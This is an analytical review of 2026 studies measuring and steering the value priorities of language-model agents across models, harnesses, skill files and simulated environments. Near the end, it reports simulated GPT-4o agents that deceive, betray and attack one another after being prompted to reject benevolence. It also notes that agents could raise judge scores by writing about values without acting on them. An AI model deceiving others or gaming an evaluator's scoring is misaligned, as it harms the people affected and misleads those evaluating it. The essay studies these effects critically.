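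The low rank of benevolence is surprising, because models usually favour it in questionnaires. Dong and colleagues argue that an agent's values differ from those of the language model inside it. They gave four models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as tasks, and the two formats produced different priorities. They also prove that two methods of measurement agree for every model when they yield the same evidence, but this theorem doesn't show how far the methods differ in practice.

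Dong and colleagues conclude that the 14 models have much the same priorities. Part of their evidence is that each model's average score over five moral values (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) fell between 5.94 and 6.27. A similar average is weak evidence of similar priorities, because when two values conflict in a task, serving one usually means serving the other less well, so models with opposite priorities can have the same average. The scores for single values varied far more. For authority, they ranged from 2.1 for Gemini 3 Flash to 7.8 for Grok 4.20.

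The rankings are better evidence, but they are mixed. For a list of 14 everyday values, the published ranks imply strong agreement between models, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.74. For the five moral values, the average is only 0.20. Loyalty ranked first for eight models, care for three, fairness for two (Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4), and authority for one (Grok 4.20). Some of this disagreement may be noise, because the moral value rankings are based on so few tasks.

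Among the everyday values, loyalty to family or group ranked first or second for 10 of the 14 models. Privacy ranked last or second to last for 13. Dong and colleagues say it did so for all 14, but their table ranks it twelfth for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The questionnaire defines privacy as having time alone, so its low rank doesn't mean that agents are careless with personal data.

The tasks may explain part of the agreement. Some options may be better whatever one's values, as in the advice questions of Huang and colleagues. If the sensible way to do a job is also the secure way, every competent agent will seem to put security first, and people doing the same job might too.

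### The software around the model

A language model needs other software to act as an agent. This software, often called a harness, supplies instructions and tools, returns the result of each action to the model and controls what stays in its context. Dong and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 in four harnesses: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, the open-source OpenClaw, and ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and acting.

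A model's highest and lowest scores for a value across the four harnesses differed by more than one point in 74 per cent of 93 cases and by more than two points in 26 per cent. In OpenClaw, conformity rose from seventh to second place among Claude's Schwartz values. The same harness could also affect two models in opposite ways. Codex lowered GPT-5.4's score for closed-mindedness from 5.96 to 3.29 but raised Kimi's from 4.18 to 7.67.

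Dong and colleagues describe these effects as comparable to the differences between model families, which they report as 0.33 to 1.25 points. But those are differences between averages over a whole list of values, which naturally vary less than scores for single values. For single moral values, the 14 models differed by 2.0 to 5.7 points.

The one-point threshold is also low for scores based on so few tasks. If four scores differ only through random error with a standard deviation of half a point, the highest and lowest will be about one point apart on average. Random error is a much less convincing explanation for the largest shifts, such as GPT-5.4's discomfort with ambiguity rising from 4.08 to 8.48 in Codex. A developer who wants to know an agent's priorities should therefore test the model in the harness it will use, and run the tasks more than once.

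### Giving agents an order of values

In the steering test, Dong and colleagues gave each of the three models a ranking of the five moral values as different as possible from its own. Claude, for example, had to put purity first and loyalty last. They put the ranking in a prompt for ReAct and in a skill file (a set of instructions stored within the harness) for the other three harnesses. The table shows how many of the five values ended up in exactly the assigned position. The steered counts for Claude are calculated from the published averages.

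| Model | No steering | Prompt | Skill file, best harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 0.7 | 1.3 | 3.7 |

A random order of five values matches the target in one position on average, so prompting did little better than chance on this measure. But the measure counts only exact matches, not partial improvements. For example, it gave no credit when the prompt moved care from fifth to second place for GPT-5.4, one place short of its target.

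The 3.7 average for skill files uses each model's best result from three harnesses, so the fairer baseline is the best of three random orders, which would match about 1.8 positions. Skill files still did much better. GPT-5.4 reproduced the whole order in Codex, and three random attempts would have about a 1 in 40 chance of producing at least one perfect match.

It is less clear that skill files work better than prompts. The two methods ran in different harnesses, which may account for some of the difference, and Claude matched three positions with both methods. The test also covered only three models, with one target order each. Dong and colleagues conclude that steering is shifting from prompts to skills, but supporting that would require comparing both methods in the same harness, with several target orders per model.

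### An agent that chooses its own goals

*Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents ValuePlanner, an agent that lives alone in a simulated house and has to decide for itself what to do. Its preference vector gives each of seven values a non-negative weight, and the agent tries to maximise the weighted sum of its value gains over all its steps. The gains depend on the situation (reading a book is worth less in the dark, for example) and shrink when the agent repeats an action.

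ValuePlanner separates deciding what to do from deciding how to do it. GPT-4.1 proposes a series of subgoals, such as a full cup or a book on a shelf, and a second copy of GPT-4.1 criticises the plan over several rounds. A conventional planning program then looks for a sequence of permitted actions that reaches each subgoal. If it finds none, the language model revises the plan. The planner stops after 15 seconds, so it may have failed only because it ran out of time, but Zhang and colleagues treat such a failure as proof that the subgoal is impossible.

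The seven values come from Schwartz's ten:

| Schwartz value | What happens to it in ValuePlanner |
|---|---|
| Hedonism, stimulation, achievement | Kept |
| Security | Split into care of the body and safety of the surroundings |
| Benevolence and conformity | Merged into stewardship, which means looking after the home |
| Self-direction | Partly absorbed into a new value, enrichment, which means making everyday activities more meaningful |
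| Power, tradition, universalism | Dropped |

These changes suit an agent that is alone, but they make the results harder to apply to people. Benevolence concerns the welfare of other people, whereas a steward can satisfy its values by watering plants and tidying up. So a real person's PVQ profile can't serve directly as ValuePlanner's weights.

### More activity, but no closer match

Zhang and colleagues compared ValuePlanner with four other methods in ten scenarios, which combined five preference vectors with two starting conditions, such as rested or exhausted. GPT-5 estimated the gains and inferred each agent's order of values from its behaviour. The alignment column shows how closely that order matches the assigned one, where 1 is a perfect match.

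| Method | Weighted value gain | Alignment with the assigned order | Different kinds of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 7.60 | 0.81 | 7.27 |
| Reflexion | 11.48 | 0.76 | 10.5 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 11.80 | 0.79 | 10.6 |
| D2A | 11.91 | 0.75 | 10.10 |
| ValuePlanner | 17.08 | 0.80 | 16.07 |

ValuePlanner's value gain was far higher than the other methods', but its alignment was no better than ReAct's. The gain is a running total, so an agent can raise it by doing more useful things, whatever its priorities. Dividing the gain by the number of kinds of action gives between 1.05 and 1.18 for all five methods. ValuePlanner evidently found more worthwhile things to do, but the results don't show that it followed its assigned priorities more closely.

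Its lead seems to come from the critic. The gain was 12.42 without criticism, about the same as for the better alternatives, and 14.61 with two rounds. The critic uses the same value definitions as the judge, so some of the improvement may come from fitting plans to the judge's criteria. Revising the plan after each completed subgoal didn't help on this measure. A version that never revised its plan scored 18.30, although the difference is small compared with the variation between runs.

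The best evidence that the weights affect behaviour comes from changing them while holding the starting state fixed. When Zhang and colleagues moved weight from hedonism to stewardship in steps of 0.1, gains in stewardship replaced gains in hedonism. They also found that stewardship and environmental security rose together, and took this as a sign that the agent reproduces the structure of Schwartz's theory. But their definitions of both values mention keeping the home orderly, which would be enough to explain the result.

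### What people saw in the agents' behaviour

In the first of two human studies, 13 people compared pairs of action sequences from different agents in the same scenario. They chose the sequence that better served each of the seven values and the one that was better overall. The study used 20 comparisons, each repeated five times. Zhang and colleagues report a strong correlation between these choices and GPT-5's estimates but give no coefficient.

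In the second study, people read 16 of ValuePlanner's action sequences and guessed the order of the agent's seven values, with three guesses per sequence (48 in total). Zhang and colleagues found that these guesses were clearly more accurate than 500 random orders for each sequence, but again give no accuracy figure.

Random orders are an easy baseline to beat. If most of the assigned orders put food and rest first, someone who assumed this of every agent could do better than chance without learning anything from the behaviour. A stricter test would check whether a guess fits the agent's own order better than it fits the other agents' orders. The study used sequences only from ValuePlanner, so it can't show that people would find ReAct's priorities harder to recognise.

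### Groups of agents with an assigned value

*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team, studied how assigned values affect a whole community. The study put 25 GPT-4o agents in a simulated settlement with three factories. Each agent needs about one unit of resources a day and starts with seven to nine. Agents can work, send messages, give resources away or attack others, and they die if their supplies run out. If the factories had equal capacity and the agents spread out evenly, they would each earn only about 0.67 units a day, less than they need.

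A short prompt told every agent either to embrace or to reject one of Schwartz's ten values. When the agents rejected benevolence or security, the population soon collapsed. The population stayed low when they embraced power or stimulation. Rejecting tradition produced a brief population boom.

Zhang and colleagues then varied the share of agents that received the prompt and found abrupt changes at intermediate shares. In the main text, a sharp change occurs when about a quarter of the agents reject benevolence, while in the appendix the change for benevolence occurs at about half. They tested only four shares above zero, with three runs each, which is too few to locate a tipping point precisely.

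The paper also describes deception and betrayal as emerging from the agents' values without further instructions. But the prompt for rejecting benevolence tells agents to ignore other people's well-being and pursue their own advantage, which comes close to an instruction to behave badly. It also goes well beyond giving benevolence a low priority. The experiment shows that a group of agents can fail when all of them act on such a prompt. It doesn't test whether an agent can balance several values in a given order of priority.

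To check that the models had adopted the values, Zhang and colleagues gave them the PVQ outside the simulation. On its 1-to-6 scale, GPT-4o's average scores for the target value were between 5.89 and 6.00 after a prompt to embrace it, and between 1.11 and 1.27 after a prompt to reject it. This is weak evidence because a model that has just read "You value tradition" can give tradition the highest score by repeating the prompt. Its answers show that it understood the prompt, but not that the value would guide its actions a week into a famine. The conformity results of Nie and colleagues showed that a model's survey answers and its judgements can move in opposite directions.

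A second measure was the share of related values that moved as Schwartz's theory predicts, with compatible values rising together and opposing ones falling. Random movements would score about 0.5. Zhang and colleagues call their scores of 0.47 to 0.51 high, but these are close to chance, so they provide no evidence that the prompts changed the other values as the theory predicts.

### What language-model judges can establish

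The program counts the survivors in the settlement, so the population figures don't depend on a judge. Most of the other results depend on a language model judging what the agents did. With a detailed rubric, the judge can reasonably report whether an agent checked a waiting list or gave a slot to a colleague, but it has much less evidence about why the agent did so. For example, an agent may check the waiting list out of fairness or because it checks every list it finds.

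Agents also write about their reasons, which can influence the judge. The rubrics in Agent-ValueBench cover what an agent pays attention to and how it interprets the evidence, as well as what it does. An agent whose skill file puts purity first might therefore raise its purity score by mentioning purity in its notes, without acting any differently. Scoring the actions separately would show how much of the steering effect was in what the agent did and how much was in what it wrote.

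The judge for ValuePlanner may have had an even more direct clue. It was instructed to ignore the table of weights when inferring an agent's priorities, which suggests that the table was part of its input. If so, the alignment scores could be high because the judge had seen the priorities it was supposed to infer, and this might also explain why all five methods scored between 0.75 and 0.81.

A separate problem is that DeepSeek V3.2 wrote the rubrics for Agent-ValueBench, scored the runs and was also one of the 14 models tested. If it misunderstood what a value requires, the mistake would affect the rubric and the scoring in the same way for every model, and could make the models' priorities look more alike than they are. The psychologists who proofread the rubrics could catch some of these mistakes. Favouritism towards its own runs would be less serious, because raising both scores in a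 task leaves the winner unchanged, so it wouldn't necessarily distort DeepSeek's measured priorities.

Some of the scoring doesn't need a language model. The environments in Agent-ValueBench are programs that keep records, so a few lines of code could check who got the appointment and whether the agent had opened the waiting list first.
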